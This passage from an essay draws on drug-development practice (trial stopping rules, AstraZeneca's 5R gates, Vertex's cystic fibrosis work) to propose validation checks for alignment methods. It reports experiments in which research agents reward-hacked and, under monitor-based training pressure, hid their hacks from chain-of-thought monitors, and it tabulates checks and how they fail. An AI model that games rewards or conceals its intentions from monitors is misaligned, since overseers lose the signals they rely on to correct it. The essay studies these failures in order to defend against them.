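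It might do so if models learn good behaviour from the detector more readily than they learn concealment. Validation also has limits. If only one model in a hundred were good to begin with, a model that passed this detector would still have only a 9% chance of being good. The developer would need a better training method, and could find one partly by comparing how often different methods produce models that pass. Discarding models that fail is also a form of selection, but it uses the detector once per model, whereas training may use it millions of times.

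Experiments with models' written reasoning show that a detector can fail when it is used in training. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a weaker model that read a stronger model's reasoning on coding tasks detected reward hacking far better than a monitor that saw only the stronger model's actions. When the researchers included the monitor's verdict in the reward, light training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but under stronger pressure they learned to hide their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz explains this result and argues that developers should never train on the signals they rely on to find misbehaviour.

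A more recent case arose by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

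If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. A developer who tracked the words alone would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. That comparison suggests that the penalty made the model less likely to mention its hacks, but it does not show that the penalty also caused the extra hacking, which might have happened anyway as training continued. This is one small run, but the effect is in the direction one would expect from OpenAI's experiments. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why.

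The monitor that found cheating in 39 methods depends on the same kind of reasoning. If a developer used its verdicts to train the next generation of research agents, those agents might cheat less, or they might stop writing about it, and either would lower the reported rate. A separate check based only on what agents do, such as counting near-identical submissions, could help show which had happened.

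### Gates and stopping rules

Each stage of drug development is a point where the company can end a project, and this check works best when the company decides in advance which results would make it stop. Otherwise, people who have spent years on a drug can usually find a reason to continue.

Clinical trials also have rules for stopping early, which address the same problem as a worn-out test. Suppose a drug does nothing and the investigators check the results five times, at equal intervals, stopping if they see a difference that would arise by chance only 5% of the time. Their overall chance of wrongly declaring an effect is about 14%. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised a widely used solution that requires very strong evidence at the first look and gradually less at later ones, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. An independent board usually examines the interim results, so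 the people running the trial cannot adjust it in response. The board may also stop a trial because the drug is causing harm or has little chance of showing a benefit.

A developer could set similar rules for research agents. It might limit how many times anyone can consult the hidden benchmark, and end a search if the audit score worsens on two successive checks. It could also appoint someone outside the project to hold the results. These rules are only a proposal, and developers would need experience to find good thresholds. Even so, a rough rule written before the search is harder to bend than a decision made while leaderboard scores are still rising.

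In 2011, after a poor decade, AstraZeneca changed its gates and began judging projects by its "5R" framework: the right target (the protein or other part of the body that a drug acts on), right tissue, right safety, right patient and right commercial potential. Researchers have to show, for example, that the target matters in the human disease and that enough of the drug reaches the relevant tissue. The company also encouraged "truth-seeking", in which teams look for reasons to stop a weak project instead of reasons to continue it.

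The company's own review, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2018, reports that the success rate from choosing a candidate drug to completing Phase III rose from 4% (about one in 25) in 2005–2010 to 19% (about one in five) in 2012–2016. Scannell and Singh attribute the benefit to predictive validity, arguing that the framework reduces the mismatch between a company's decisions and what happens to patients.

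The comparison has no control group. AstraZeneca started from a rate below the industry average, so some improvement was likely anyway. It also changed which diseases it worked on and how many projects it ran. Few drugs go from selection to the end of Phase III within five years, so each figure must combine the success rates of different drugs at different stages. A drug may also complete Phase III successfully by improving a surrogate. The nearly fivefold rise is large enough that better decisions probably contributed, but we can't tell from the figures how much they contributed, or which of the five criteria mattered most.

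Vertex's development of drugs for cystic fibrosis shows how a good early check can work. The disease comes from a faulty channel that carries chloride in and out of cells. Vertex looked for drugs that restored the channel's function in cells taken from patients. The same channel controls the salt in sweat, so doctors could measure within days whether a drug was working in a person, and the change in sweat predicted later improvement in the lungs. Scannell and Singh credit this success partly to the choice of problem, because a single, well-understood defect causes the disease. Few diseases offer these advantages, and deception in a language model probably has no single cause that researchers could measure as directly.

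For alignment methods, comparable gates might run from small models to larger ones, then to simulated deployment, a limited release and finally general use. The study of ten failures covered the first two steps. It did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using a method early in a model's training. It also notes that audits are only proxies for how a model behaves once deployed, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Without a benchmark, even a strict gate could not check for those failures.

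### What each check can catch

The table lists the main checks in roughly the order a developer could use them. It includes checks available before the search and the confirmatory trial, the last check that medicine relies on.

| Check | Wrong target it can catch | How early | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying methods that ought to fail | A score that a crude shortcut can raise | Before the search | A few extra tests | Shortcuts that nobody thought to try |
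| Planted flaws, with unflawed models as controls | An audit that overlooks known kinds of flaw | Before the search | Days to months of work on each model | Flaws that arise or hide in other ways |
| Comparing effects across training methods | A benchmark whose gains do not appear on an independent measure | Before the search | Dozens of training runs | Errors that both measures share |
| Several benchmarks with a geometric mean | A quirk of one benchmark | In every round | Three to five times as much testing | A quirk that all the benchmarks share |
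| Limits on side effects | A score that rises when a model refuses more or loses ability | In every round | Several hundred extra questions per method | Small losses, and abilities that nobody tests |
| Written plans and code review | Gains from leaked data or banned methods | Before each method runs | A monitor must read every submission | Honest work on an invalid proxy |
| Check-ins and transcript monitoring | Agents chasing the score instead of the task | During the search | More computing, and people to examine suspicious cases | Intentions that agents do not reveal |
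| A new agent repeats the method from a short summary | Gains that depend on particular test examples | After any improvement | One more training run | Shortcuts that are easy to describe |
| A hidden benchmark | Gains that depend on the benchmarks used in the search | At intervals, or after the search | One more benchmark, which wears out with use | Shortcuts that also work on the hidden benchmark |
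| An audit kept out of the search | Better scores without better behaviour in new situations | Before release | Hundreds of simulated conversations | Models that behave well only when tested |
| A trial on a larger model | Methods that work only on small models | Before release | A more expensive training run | Changes that appear only in still more capable models |
| A limited release or a trial that measures outcomes | An invalid proxy, if the harm is common enough to count | After people or patients are exposed | Weeks to years, and possibly real harm | Rare or delayed harm, and mistakes that nobody can reverse |
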